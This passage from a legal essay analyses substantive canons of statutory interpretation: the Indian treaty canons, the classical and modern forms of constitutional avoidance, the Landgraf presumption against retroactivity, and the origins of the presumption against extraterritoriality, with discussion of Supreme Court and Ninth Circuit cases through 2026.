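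Collins also argues, on democratic grounds, that tribes have a stronger claim to protection than the states did in *Gregory*. For most of American history, Congress legislated about tribes with almost no Indian influence, and often at the urging of the tribes' enemies, so tribes had far less chance than the states of defending themselves in Congress.

The best argument for the abrogation rule is that governments should keep their promises. The United States received land in exchange for its commitments and still has the land. If Congress wants to keep the land but cancel what the tribe was promised, it should at least have to decide to do so openly. This argument does not depend on treating tribes as weak. It also avoids much of the vagueness of the federalism rule, because a judge can start from a signed document instead of an idea of the usual balance between federal and state power. It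 gives less support to the ambiguity canon, which applies to many statutes unrelated to any treaty.

### Doubts on the Court

In her 2010 article, Barrett noted that the ambiguity canon had spread from treaties to statutes with little explanation. Her view matters because she is, according to *Turtle Talk*, the Court's swing vote in Indian law. Other justices raised doubts during argument in *Ysleta del Sur Pueblo v. Texas*, a 2022 case about bingo. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Courts Stop Using "Substantive" Canons of Construction?*, Justice Samuel Alito asked what the canon was based on, and Justice Elena Kagan wondered whether courts should discard substantive canons altogether. Gorsuch compared the canon to sovereign immunity because under both, courts hesitate to assume that Congress has allowed interference with a separate government.

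Kavanaugh distinguished canons that apply only when a text is ambiguous from stricter rules that require a plain statement, and asked what constitutional value would justify putting the Indian canon in the second group. In February 2026, Gluck reported in *The major debate over major questions in the tariffs decision* that Kavanaugh had questioned the canon's legitimacy and would use it only as a tie-breaker.

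These doubts are mainly about the ambiguity canon. The abrogation rule has a separate foundation, because courts are also reluctant to find that Congress has silently broken treaties with foreign countries. In *Menominee*, Douglas wrote that judges should not "lightly" assume that Congress intended to break a treaty, a formula he took from a 1934 case about a treaty with Britain.

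## Constitutional avoidance: the classical and modern forms

In 1804 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that courts should never read an Act of Congress as violating international law if any other reading was possible. Kelley (2001), in *Avoiding Constitutional Questions as a Three-Branch Problem*, identifies this remark as the first trace of constitutional avoidance, the practice of reading a statute so that the court does not have to hold, or possibly hold, it unconstitutional. Any part of the Constitution can trigger avoidance, whereas the rules on immunity and treaties are each tied to a particular subject. Kelley counts nearly thirty cases in about a decade in which the Supreme Court used avoidance or a justice urged the Court to use it.

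### Three kinds of avoidance

Judges use "avoidance" for three practices that can lead to different results. Suppose a Quiet Parks Act fines anyone who "solicits visitors" in a national park and gives rangers 30 days to file a charge. A ranger charges Dana with asking hikers to sign a petition. The judge thinks "solicits" probably covers requests for signatures, though it might cover only requests for money. If it covers signatures, the Act may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

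Under procedural avoidance, the judge tries to decide the case without considering the Constitution. If the ranger filed the charge late, the judge dismisses it without deciding whether the Act covers petitions or whether Congress could ban them. This practice affects only the order in which a court takes up questions and does not change what the statute means.

If the ranger filed on time, the judge has to interpret the Act. Under classical avoidance, the judge decides whether a ban on collecting signatures would be unconstitutional. If it would, the judge reads the Act as covering only requests for money and does not fine Dana. If it would not, the judge keeps the better reading, which also covers signatures, and fines her.

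Under modern avoidance, the judge asks only whether the ban would raise a serious constitutional doubt. If so, Dana goes free, even if a full examination would have shown that Congress could ban petitions in parks.

| A ban on collecting signatures would be | No canon | Classical avoidance | Modern avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly constitutional | Dana pays | Dana pays | Dana pays |
| Seriously doubtful, but constitutional in the end | Dana pays | Dana pays | Dana goes free |
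| Unconstitutional | Dana goes free and the court strikes down the ban | Dana goes free and the Act survives in a narrower form | Dana goes free and the Act survives in a narrower form |

The two canons differ only in the middle row, where modern avoidance works like a clear-statement rule. The judge rejects the better reading of a valid law because the text isn't explicit enough. Neither canon helps Dana if the Act has only one plausible reading. If it banned "asking for money or signatures", the judge would have to decide whether it was constitutional.

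### How doubt became enough

Nineteenth-century courts mostly practised classical avoidance. Kelley reports that when a reading raised constitutional doubts but was not actually unconstitutional, courts generally kept it and rejected the challenge. In *Hooper v. California* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against arranging insurance for residents with out-of-state companies that had not met the state's requirements. Justice Edward White wrote that courts must try "every reasonable construction" to save a statute from unconstitutionality.

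Justice White changed the test for avoidance in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909). Congress had forbidden railways to carry most goods in which they had an interest, "direct or indirect", mainly to separate the Pennsylvania railways from the coal business. The government argued that a railway had such an interest in coal if it owned shares in the mining company. White rejected this reading because it raised "grave and doubtful constitutional questions", without deciding those questions.

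He thought classical avoidance put courts in the absurd position of having to declare a reading unconstitutional and then hold that the declaration was unnecessary because another reading was available. That looked like an advisory opinion, which federal courts may not give. But the declaration is necessary, as Dana's case shows, because the judge has no reason to abandon the better reading until finding it unconstitutional.

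Kelley also points to the politics of the time. The Court was striking down many economic regulations, and judges who disapproved, including Justice Louis Brandeis, wanted ways to hold it back. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), shareholders of an Alabama power company challenged the company's contract with a federal electricity project. The Court upheld the government's power to make the contract. Brandeis agreed with the result but thought the Court should have rejected the suit without considering the Constitution, because the shareholders had no right to bring it.

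In *Ashwander*, Brandeis listed seven rules for avoiding constitutional questions. Under one, courts should decide a case on another ground if they can. Under another, when a statute raises serious constitutional doubt, they should look for a "fairly possible" reading that avoids the question. Lawyers still cite *Ashwander* for both rules, which helps explain why people confuse the first, procedural avoidance, with the second, the modern canon.

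### Church schools and handbills

*National Labor Relations Board v. Catholic Bishop of Chicago* (1979) made the canon much stronger. The Board, the federal agency that oversees relations between employers and unions, had ordered Catholic high schools to bargain with unions of lay teachers. The governing Act covered every "employer" except those on a short list, which did not include church schools.

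Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, saw a significant risk to religious freedom. If a school said it had dismissed a teacher for religious reasons, for example, the Board might have to judge whether the school was sincere. Burger therefore looked for an "affirmative intention of the Congress clearly expressed" to cover church-school teachers, and found none.

Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that the Court had invented a new test. The usual canon required a fairly possible reading, and he did not think an exception for church schools could fairly be read into a list of exceptions that omitted it. In 1947 the House had passed a bill exempting religious and educational non-profits, but Congress left that exemption out of the final law. Brennan's reading of the Act was better. As in *Gregory*, the majority could reach its result only by demanding that Congress mention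 a group its general words already covered.

In *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Florida Gulf Coast Building & Construction Trades Council* (1988), a union in a dispute with a contractor building a department store at a Tampa mall gave shoppers handbills asking them to stay away from the whole mall. The National Labor Relations Board found that this broke a law against attempts to "threaten, coerce, or restrain" businesses outside the dispute. Justice Byron White thought a ban on peaceful handbills would raise serious free-speech problems, so the Court held that merely persuading shoppers was not coercion.

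White wrote that courts should choose the safer reading unless it is "plainly contrary to the intent of Congress". Burger had asked instead whether Congress clearly wanted the risky result, but both tests lead to the safer reading when Congress has said nothing specific. White also conceded that courts would normally have deferred to the Board's interpretation, but he gave avoidance priority over that deference.

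### One meaning for every detainee

When people have been ordered to leave the United States, a statute says that the government "may" keep some of them in custody after a 90-day removal period. Some have no country that will take them. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Supreme Court thought that detaining lawfully admitted immigrants indefinitely would raise a serious constitutional problem, so it read the statute as allowing detention only for as long as reasonably necessary to arrange removal. It treated six months as presumptively reasonable. The New Republic's *The Obscure Legal Doctrine Guiding the Supreme Court Into Oblivion*, which attacks the Court's recent use of avoidance, counts *Zadvydas* among the more sensible examples.

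*Clark v. Martinez* (2005) concerned two Cubans who had arrived in the 1980 Mariel boatlift. The government had let them into the country without formally admitting them, detained them after they committed crimes, and could not send them back to Cuba. The Constitution may protect such people less than it protects admitted immigrants, so holding them indefinitely might have been lawful.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for seven justices, ruled for the Cubans anyway. The same sentence of the statute covered both groups, and he thought giving it a different meaning for each would be to "invent a statute rather than interpret one". If one application of a provision requires a narrow reading, that reading governs every application. Scalia had dissented in *Zadvydas*, but he thought the Court had to apply its interpretation consistently.

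Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that people could now benefit from constitutional doubts about somebody else's case, which the ordinary rules for constitutional challenges seldom allow. This is a real drawback, because doubt about a few cases can narrow a statute in thousands where no doubt exists. But Scalia answered, convincingly as a matter of interpretation, that the word "may" cannot include a six-month limit for one detainee and no limit for another.

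He also described the canon as a way of choosing between plausible readings, on the presumption that Congress did not intend the one that raises serious constitutional doubts. *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018) depended on whether a reading was plausible. Immigration officers had held Alejandro Rodriguez, a permanent resident from Mexico, for three years while he fought removal. An appeals court read several detention statutes to require a hearing every six months at which a detainee could seek release.

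Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the statutes could not be read to include that requirement. One statute required officers to detain certain people until their proceedings ended, and another let officers release certain immigrants with criminal records "only if" doing so was necessary to protect a witness. A court using the canon, he wrote, must "interpret the statute, not rewrite it". He called *Zadvydas* a notably generous use of avoidance and distinguished it partly because the statute in that case said "may", which leaves more room for an unstated limit than "shall". The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether the Constitution itself required hearings. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the statutes could be read to allow bail.

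### A utility district and a tax on going uninsured

According to Katyal and Schmidt (2015), the Court had recently used avoidance to settle some of its most divisive cases and had generally presented it as judicial restraint. Two rulings by Chief Justice John Roberts show how much the form of avoidance matters.

*Northwest Austin Municipal Utility District No. One v. Holder* (2009), usually called *NAMUDNO*, concerned the Voting Rights Act, which required certain places with a history of racial discrimination, most of them in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. A small Texas utility district with an elected board asked for an exemption and argued that, if it couldn't get one, the requirement was unconstitutional. The Act let a "political subdivision" with a clean record apply for an exemption, but defined the term as a county or another body that registers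 voters, and the district did not register voters.

Roberts held that the district could apply anyway, and seven justices joined him. He argued that the definition did not control this part of the Act. Only 17 of more than 12,000 covered places had won an exemption since 1982, and he reasoned that Congress could not have wanted the exemption to be so hard to get. The reading is strained, since statutory definitions normally apply throughout a statute, and the Court probably would not have adopted it without the constitutional question.

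Roberts still discussed the constitutional question at length, writing that the Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs". His opinion for five justices in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) quoted this standard and struck down the formula for deciding which places the requirement covered. He added that Congress could have updated the formula after *NAMUDNO* but had not. The *NAMUDNO* opinion thus postponed the constitutional ruling by four years and supplied part of its reasoning.

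In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Roberts used the classical form. The Affordable Care Act said that most Americans "shall" have health insurance and that those who did not must pay a "penalty" with their taxes. Roberts thought the most natural reading was that Congress had ordered people to buy insurance, and he concluded that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend that far. But he found it "fairly possible" to read the law as merely taxing people who went without insurance, and four other justices joined him in upholding it as a tax.

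Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of those four, asked why Roberts had discussed the commerce power at all if the law was valid as a tax. He replied that he would have had no reason to consider the tax reading if Congress could order people to buy insurance under that power. His reply also answers White's 1909 complaint that classical avoidance produces needless constitutional rulings.

Four dissenters said that Roberts had rewritten the statute. His opinion was open to that charge because he had also held that the payment was *not* a tax under a separate law that bars suits to block a tax before it is paid. He explained that Congress's choice of label could determine whether one of its statutes triggered another, but could not change its constitutional powers.

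Fish (2016), in *Constitutional Avoidance as Interpretation and as Remedy*, offers a different defence. He argues that the Court was in effect using avoidance as a remedy, a way to repair an unconstitutional law, without admitting it. Canadian courts openly separate interpretation from remedy, while judges in Britain and New Zealand, who cannot strike down statutes, protect rights through creative interpretation instead. On Fish's view, Roberts had to show only that treating the payment as a tax did less damage than striking it down, not that Congress had written a tax. The defence works only for classical avoidance, because a court must find a constitutional violation before it can repair one.

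### The case against avoiding mere doubts

Judge Henry Friendly wrote in the 1960s that questioning the modern canon was "rather like challenging Holy Writ", but he complained that courts applied it only when they wanted to. Later critics have focused on its effects on the Constitution and on statutes.

Judge Richard Posner argued that modern avoidance enlarges the Constitution by creating a zone of things that the Constitution *might* forbid, where Congress also has trouble legislating. Adrian Vermeule, the law professor whose terms "classical" and "modern" Kelley borrows, likewise noted that courts may reject a reading that they would have upheld had they decided the constitutional question. In *Clark*, the zone Posner described extended to people whose own detention may have raised no serious constitutional doubt.

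The best reply is that Congress can enter the zone if it says so plainly. Ernest Young has also argued, for clear-statement rules generally, that a margin of safety may protect constitutional values that courts find hard to enforce directly. But the first reply depends on Congress being able to legislate again, and often it cannot. There is also no reason given to think the margin will be the right size, because a judge needs only a "serious doubt" to create one.

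A second objection is that the canon lets judges rewrite statutes while claiming to defer to Congress. Frederick Schauer argued that a strained reading may intrude on Congress as much as striking down the statute under its natural reading. Kelley adds that Congress may have knowingly passed a law close to the constitutional line, and may have been right that it was valid. Like Breyer in a 1998 opinion that Kelley quotes, defenders answer that the canon preserves laws that courts might otherwise strike down. They can add that *Jennings* now bars judges from adopting readings that the text cannot support.

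Breyer's answer is persuasive for classical avoidance. Once a judge has found the better reading unconstitutional, Congress will get either a narrower law or none, and it would usually prefer the narrower one. Goldman (2017), in *The Classical Avoidance Canon as a Principle of Good-Faith Construction*, accordingly treats the older canon as a way of reading a legislature's work in good faith. Breyer's answer is much weaker for modern avoidance. In the middle row of Dana's table, the law was never at risk of being struck down, and the canon deprived Congress of part of it.

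Avoidance also does not reliably prevent constitutional rulings. Kelley argues that it often changes their form and timing instead. A judge has to study the Constitution to find a serious doubt, and may announce the doubt without the care that a binding decision would require, as happened in *NAMUDNO*. Still, the doubt is not binding, so a later court can reject it after fuller argument, and Congress has time to respond. After *NAMUDNO*, Congress had four years to revise the Voting Rights Act formula and did not, a failure of Congress at least as much as of the canon.

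Kelley's own objection rests on the President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. When a court rejects an agency's reading because it *might* be unconstitutional, as in *DeBartolo*, the court may be preventing the executive from carrying out a valid law. Kelley would abolish the canon and judge each reading by ordinary interpretation and by whether it actually violates the Constitution. The obvious answer is that agencies tend to read their own powers generously, and people in detention should not have to rely on their jailer's view of the Constitution. Part of the objection also lost its force in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what statutes mean instead of deferring to agencies.

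The Court may have become less comfortable with the canon. Krishnakumar (2019), in *Passive Avoidance*, found that after early criticism for rewriting statutes, the Roberts Court began reading in exceptions and conditions to avoid constitutional problems, without naming the canon or discussing those problems. This makes it harder to check whether the constitutional doubt was serious, and harder for Congress to know what it would have to say to get a different result.

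### Two rulings in one week

In June 2026 the justices disagreed twice about procedural avoidance. The Supreme Court could have decided *Landor*, the case about the Rastafarian prisoner's hair, by ruling that the statute did not allow damages. It instead held that the Constitution barred suits against officers who had not consented. In a footnote, Justice Neil Gorsuch called avoiding constitutional questions a "prudential rule", not a mechanical one. He thought precedent readily answered the constitutional question, which was also narrower in one respect because it left open whether the statute ever allowed damages.

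Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the rule was flexible but wrote that "there is prudence behind a prudential rule". Striking down part of an Act of Congress is a delicate and comparatively final step. She accepted that a court might sometimes start with an easy and narrow constitutional question, but thought this one was neither, since the answer affected many other funding statutes. She was clearly right that the question was broad, whereas a ruling on the words of one prison statute would not have affected Congress's spending power.

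The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) a week later. President Trump had ordered officials not to recognise the citizenship of children born in the United States if the mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof", and a federal statute first passed in 1940 uses the same phrase. The trial court had found the order violated both.

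Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the order violated the Constitution. He relied on the common law, the history of the Amendment and *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), in which the Court recognised the citizenship of a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents. He did not explain why the Court did not rule on the statute alone.

In his separate opinion in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), Kavanaugh voted against the President's order restricting birthright citizenship on statutory grounds alone. *Wong Kim Ark* had treated the exceptions to birthright citizenship, such as the children of foreign diplomats, as a closed list. He reasoned that if Congress had wanted to add exceptions in 1940, it would not have copied the words the Court had interpreted that way, and that every administration until 2025 had understood the statute to contain only those exceptions. He called this ground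 "narrow and straightforward" and considered the constitutional question neither. He still answered that question because the majority had, and concluded that Congress could create the President's exceptions by statute.

Kavanaugh thought the statute was clear and that the Court should therefore have stopped there. He was not using the modern canon, which would have required him to reject a reading of the statute because it raised constitutional doubts.

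Just Security's *Counting the Votes in the Supreme Court's Birthright Citizenship Decision* (2026) defends the majority by arguing that the *Ashwander* rule is for uncertain constitutional questions, and that *Wong Kim Ark* had settled this one. It adds that a ruling on the statute alone would have wrongly suggested that Congress was free to change the answer. This argument has force, because families need to know whether a child's citizenship depends on the next election. But four justices rejected the majority's reading of the Constitution, which is some evidence that the question was still open. The majority could also have ruled on the statute and said that it saw no reason to doubt *Wong Kim Ark*.

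Kavanaugh had joined Gorsuch's opinion in *Landor*, including the footnote, while Jackson and the two justices who joined her dissent there were all in the *Barbara* majority. None of them had to change principles, since each could say that precedent settled one case and not the other. This is also the weakness of the exception for settled questions, because a judge who is confident about the Constitution will tend to find that precedent has settled the question.

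The choice of ground had immediate practical consequences. Within two weeks of the ruling, members of Congress had introduced at least three bills to write limits like the President's into the statute. If the Court had relied only on the statute, such a law would have raised a new constitutional question. After *Barbara*, the American Immigration Lawyers Association dismissed any such bill as posturing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) notes that opponents of the ruling could seek a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

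## Retroactivity: Landgraf v. USI Film Products

Congress often changes the law while courts are hearing cases about earlier events. Under the presumption against retroactivity, courts will not read a statute as attaching new legal consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly provided for it. Modern avoidance depends on doubt about whether Congress may pass a law, but this presumption usually applies to laws Congress may pass.

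### Lawful but disfavoured

The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time or increase the penalty afterwards, but since 1798 the Supreme Court has applied that ban only to criminal punishment. A retroactive civil statute generally needs only a rational purpose, unless it takes property or violates another specific constitutional guarantee. In 1976, for example, the Court let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. Congress may also have good reasons to legislate retroactively, such as correcting a mistake or stopping people from exploiting a loophole while a bill is pending.

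Courts are still wary of retroactive laws, partly because nobody can obey a rule that does not yet exist. People also rely on current law when they make decisions, as when a company decides how much insurance to buy or a defendant decides whether to plead guilty. Even people who did not consider the law may reasonably expect a finished transaction to stay finished. Legislators also already know whom a retroactive law will burden, so they may be tempted to use it to punish an unpopular group.

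### The harassment claim

Barbara Landgraf worked at a Texas plastic-bag factory, where a co-worker repeatedly harassed her with sexual remarks and physical contact. She resigned in January 1986, a few days after the company had reprimanded and transferred him. A trial judge found that the harassment had happened but was not severe enough to justify her resignation. At the time, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 offered remedies such as reinstatement and back pay, but no damages. Since Landgraf had not lost her job because of the violation, she received nothing.

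While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let victims of intentional discrimination recover compensatory and punitive damages and request a jury trial. The Act provided only that it would "take effect upon enactment". A 1990 bill had expressly covered pending cases, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and the 1991 Act had no similar provision. Justice John Paul Stevens thought it highly probable that legislators had been unable to agree and had left the question to the courts.

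In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Justice Stevens wrote for a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court and set out the test for retroactivity that courts still use. A court first asks whether Congress expressly prescribed the period the statute covers. If Congress did, the court follows that instruction. If not, the court asks whether applying the statute would impair rights a party had when he acted, increase his liability for past conduct, or add new duties to completed transactions. If it would do any of these, the court presumes that Congress did not intend that result unless there is clear evidence that it did.

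A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. A ban on gambling hurts a person who has half built a casino, but it applies only to gambling after the ban.

The new damages clearly increased the company's liability for the harassment, so Landgraf lost. Justice Harry Blackmun, the only dissenter, saw nothing unjust in making an employer pay for conduct that had been illegal for almost thirty years. Stevens conceded that the company could hardly claim surprise. But the size of a possible award affects how much employers spend on preventing harassment, and he thought it somewhat unfair to add a burden afterwards, even when the conduct was plainly wrong. Blackmun's point is a good answer to the concern about notice, but it does not address employers' reliance on the old limits on damages.

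### Which event counts?

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, agreed that Landgraf should lose but proposed a different test. He objected that Stevens had looked for a clear statement in legislative history, when only the enacted text should count. He also argued that courts should identify the activity a rule regulates and apply the rule only to activity that occurs after it takes effect. For example, a rule about expert witnesses regulates what happens at trial, so it applies to any later trial, even if the dispute arose before the rule took effect.

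The two tests usually give the same answer. Suppose a private boat leaks fuel into a lake, and Congress then amends the Clean Lakes Act.

| Amendment passed after the spill | Does it apply to this spill? | Stevens's reason | Scalia's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners must pay double the cost of the clean-up | Only if Congress clearly said so | It increases liability for a past act | It regulates spills, and this one came first |
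| State courts may hear these claims as well as federal courts | Yes | It changes which court decides, not what the owner owes | It regulates the power of courts, which they will use later |
| A judge may order the owner to repair a leaking tank | Yes | The order affects only future conduct | The remedy aims to prevent future harm |

The Court had treated injunctions this way long before *Landgraf*. In 1921 it applied new limits on injunctions in labour disputes to one that a trial judge had issued before Congress passed the limits.

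Calling a law jurisdictional does not determine whether it applies to past conduct. In *Hughes Aircraft Co. v. United States ex rel. Schumer* (1997), the Court considered an amendment that let private whistleblowers sue over frauds the government already knew about. Before the amendment, no court could hear such a suit. The justices unanimously refused to apply the amendment to earlier frauds because it exposed companies to a new kind of claim rather than merely moving an existing claim to another court.

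### Guilty pleas and trips abroad

Courts need clear evidence to apply a law retroactively, but they may rely on ordinary inference to conclude that a law covers only the future. The Supreme Court relied on such an inference in *Lindh v. Murphy* (1997). Aaron Lindh, a Wisconsin prisoner, had asked the federal courts for habeas corpus, a remedy for unlawful detention. In 1996, while his case was pending, Congress made it harder for federal courts to overturn state convictions. It expressly applied a chapter on death-penalty cases to pending petitions but did not say the same of the general chapter. Justice David Souter, writing for five justices, inferred that Congress meant the general chapter to cover only later petitions.

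In a footnote, Souter wrote that where the Court had found that Congress authorized a truly retroactive effect, the statute's language was "so clear that it could sustain only one interpretation".

*INS v. St. Cyr* (2001) applied that standard to immigration law. Enrico St. Cyr, a lawful permanent resident from Haiti, pleaded guilty in March 1996 to selling drugs. The conviction made him deportable, but immigration officials could let him stay, and in recent years they had granted about half of the requests for such relief. Congress abolished this relief later in 1996. The government argued that deportation was not a punishment for the old crime, and that Congress had replaced the whole system.

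Stevens, again writing for five justices, held that St. Cyr could still ask for relief. Congress had expressly made other parts of the same law retroactive but had not clearly done so for this one. The reliance argument was also unusually strong, because defendants who plead guilty give up a trial in exchange for some benefit, and many immigrants would have chosen a plea partly to keep their chance of staying in the country.

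Humberto Fernandez-Vargas, who had made no such bargain, returned to the United States illegally in 1982 after a deportation, started a trucking business in Utah and later married an American citizen. The 1996 law let officials revive an old deportation order against someone who had returned illegally, and it blocked most ways of avoiding removal. In *Fernandez-Vargas v. Gonzales* (2006), eight justices held that applying the law to him was not retroactive. Souter reasoned that it applied because Fernandez-Vargas chose to remain after it took effect, not because he had crossed the border in 1982. Congress had also given people in his position about six months to leave before the new rules began.

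In *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012), the Justices disagreed about which event to use when deciding whether a law was being applied retroactively. Panagis Vartelas, a permanent resident from Greece, pleaded guilty in 1994 to a conspiracy involving counterfeit traveller's cheques. At that time he could make short trips abroad without risking his right to return. Under a 1996 immigration law, officials could treat a resident with a conviction like his as a newcomer asking for admission. They did so in 2003, when he returned from a week visiting his parents in Greece.

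Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six justices, held that the law attached a new disability to the old crime, since Vartelas could no longer travel abroad without risking being refused reentry. He did not have to prove that he relied on the earlier rule, although she thought he probably had. Scalia dissented, arguing that the law regulated people entering the country and that Vartelas had entered after it took effect.

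Ginsburg accepted that some laws may take old convictions into account without being retroactive, such as a law that addresses a present danger by keeping people convicted of sex crimes against children out of jobs with children. She reasoned that Congress had no comparable worry about a resident's week in Greece, since he was, if anything, more dangerous while he stayed in the United States. Her answer is persuasive on these facts, but it requires judges to decide what danger Congress had in mind. Scalia's test avoids that question, but it lets Congress impose almost any penalty for an old act by attaching it to something the person will have to do later.

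### Punitive damages for the embassy bombings

In 1998 al-Qaeda set off truck bombs outside the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Victims and their families sued Sudan for helping the group. In 2008 Congress created a new federal claim against state sponsors of terrorism, provided that damages "may include" punitive damages, and let certain plaintiffs bring the claim for earlier attacks. A trial court awarded about $4.3 billion in punitive damages, but an appeals court set aside that part of the award because it thought Congress had not clearly made punitive damages retroactive.

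The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Opati v. Republic of Sudan* (2020). As Howe (2020) explains in *Unanimous ruling for plaintiffs on punitive damages for embassy bombings*, the Court found that Congress had clearly authorized punitive damages under the new claim and had clearly made that claim available for certain past attacks. Sudan replied that the words "may include" left room for doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Permits Retroactive Punitive Damages Against Sudan in Terrorism Cases*, the Court thought "may" only gave judges discretion over the award.

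Sudan also asked for a new rule requiring a "super-clear statement" before a court applied punitive damages to past conduct. The request had some basis in *Landgraf*, which had warned that retroactive punitive damages could raise a serious constitutional question. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that a defendant who thinks such damages are unconstitutional should challenge them directly, which Sudan had not done, rather than ask a court to ignore what Congress plainly wrote. He also doubted that judges could determine how much clearer a "super-clear" statement would have to be than an ordinary clear one.

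That answer is sound, because a court that kept demanding more clarity would in effect strike down the damages without deciding whether the Constitution forbade them. Still, Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* concludes that clarity often depends on the reader, since eight justices found the statute perfectly clear after the appeals court had not.

The Court left open whether the presumption protects foreign governments. In *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004), a woman sued to recover paintings that the Nazis had taken from her family, and the Court applied the 1976 immunity statute to events that happened decades before it was enacted. Gibson Dunn, which represented the winning side in *Opati*, explains that *Altmann* held that the presumption did not apply to that statute. Foreign immunity is a courtesy that the United States can withdraw, so a foreign government has less reason to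 count on keeping it.

### Is a "clarifying" amendment retroactive?

Congress may amend a law to confirm what it thinks the law meant all along. Applying the amendment to old conduct seems harmless if the law has not really changed, but if a court has already read the law differently, the amendment can make someone liable who had won under that reading.

That happened in *Ratha v. Rubicon Resources, LLC* (2026), in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Seven Cambodian villagers said that a Thai seafood factory had confiscated their passports and forced them to work. Rubicon, an American company, had tried to sell the factory's shrimp to Walmart, which turned away fourteen containers over concerns about working conditions. Rubicon sold none of the shrimp in the United States during the relevant period. A federal statute let victims sue anyone who "knowingly benefits"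 from a trafficking venture, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that trying to benefit was not enough.

The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on December 5, 2022. Fifteen days later, three senators proposed adding "or attempts or conspires to benefit" to the statute, under the heading "Technical and clarifying update to civil remedy". The Senate passed the change the same day, and it became law in January 2023. Congress did not say whether the amendment applied to past conduct. The villagers asked the trial court to reopen their case, but the court refused.

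Some earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had exempted clarifying amendments from *Landgraf*. All eleven judges who reheard the case agreed that this exemption was wrong, that the amendment increased Rubicon's liability, and that the presumption therefore applied. They split six to five over whether Congress had clearly overcome the presumption.

Judge Susan Graber, writing for the majority, relied on four facts together:

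- Congress had called the change "clarifying".
- The old statute had two plausible readings.
- Two other appeals courts had read it more broadly than the Ninth Circuit.
- Congress had acted quickly after the 2022 ruling.

She added that retroactivity was less unfair here than usual, because attempting to benefit from forced labour was already a crime.

Judge Consuelo Callahan responded by citing *Rivers v. Roadway Express*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Landgraf*. *Rivers* concerned another section of the 1991 Act, which had overturned a Supreme Court ruling on race discrimination. The Court was willing to assume that most legislators thought the ruling wrong and a departure from the law's previous meaning. It reasoned that this explained why they might have wanted to change the law retroactively, but did not show that they had done so. Callahan also denied that the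 other appeals courts had disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. In her view, their cases concerned people who had themselves committed trafficking offences, not outsiders who hoped to profit.

Callahan has the better argument. Each of Graber's four facts helps show that Congress disliked the 2022 ruling, but under *Rivers* that is not enough to make the amendment retroactive. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Congress Amends the TVPRA to Correct Ninth Circuit's Erroneous Ruling in Ratha* reports that human-rights groups had asked Congress to clarify the statute. That too explains why Congress acted, but it doesn't show what Congress decided about old cases. The criminal ban is a weak ground for distinguishing *Landgraf*, since the harassment there was also illegal. Graber took the lack of debate as a sign that legislators saw no real change in the law, but in *Bass*, the case about the felon's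 guns, the Supreme Court treated a similar silence as a reason to doubt that Congress had faced the question.

Graber's strongest point is that Congress legislated while the Ninth Circuit's old exemption was still in force. A drafter who knew those cases could have thought the word "clarifying" was enough. The drafters in *Dellmuth* similarly could not have predicted a stricter rule on immunity. But the heading might mean "this always covered attempts" or just "this now covers attempts," so it has more than one possible interpretation.

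The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market legal group, had urged the court to abandon the exemption. WLF's *Ratha v. Rubicon Resources LLC* (2026) criticizes the court for merely moving its "clarifying" analysis into the last step of the *Landgraf* test. In practice, a defendant can now argue that a clarifying label is not enough by itself, a point the majority accepted.

In July 2026, Rubicon asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its two questions, listed in SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on July 23, 2026* (2026), are whether a later amendment can justify reopening a final judgment, and whether the Ninth Circuit should have reviewed the trial court's other reasons for ruling against the villagers. Neither concerns what counts as clear evidence of retroactive intent, so Rubicon could win without changing how the Ninth Circuit treats clarifying amendments.

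## Conduct abroad: Morrison and the two-step test

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, courts read a federal statute as applying only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated that it also applies abroad. Congress can still apply its laws abroad, and it has, for example, made it a crime to kill an American in another country. The presumption depends on where something happened, not on who the defendant is, so it is separate from the foreign immunity at issue in *CIMEX*.

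### Respect for another country's territory

The presumption against extraterritoriality grew out of international law. In the early nineteenth century, a country's right to make law mostly ended at its borders, and American courts assumed, as Marshall had written in 1804, that Congress did not mean to violate international law. *The New (Old) Presumption Against Extraterritoriality*, by law professor William Dodge on Transnational Litigation Blog, traces the presumption to these two ideas.

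International law later became less strict about borders, but the Supreme Court kept the presumption and based it instead on comity, the respect governments show for each other's authority. In *American Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co.* (1909), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that judging a defendant by any law except that of the place where he acted would interfere with another sovereign, which "justly might resent" it.

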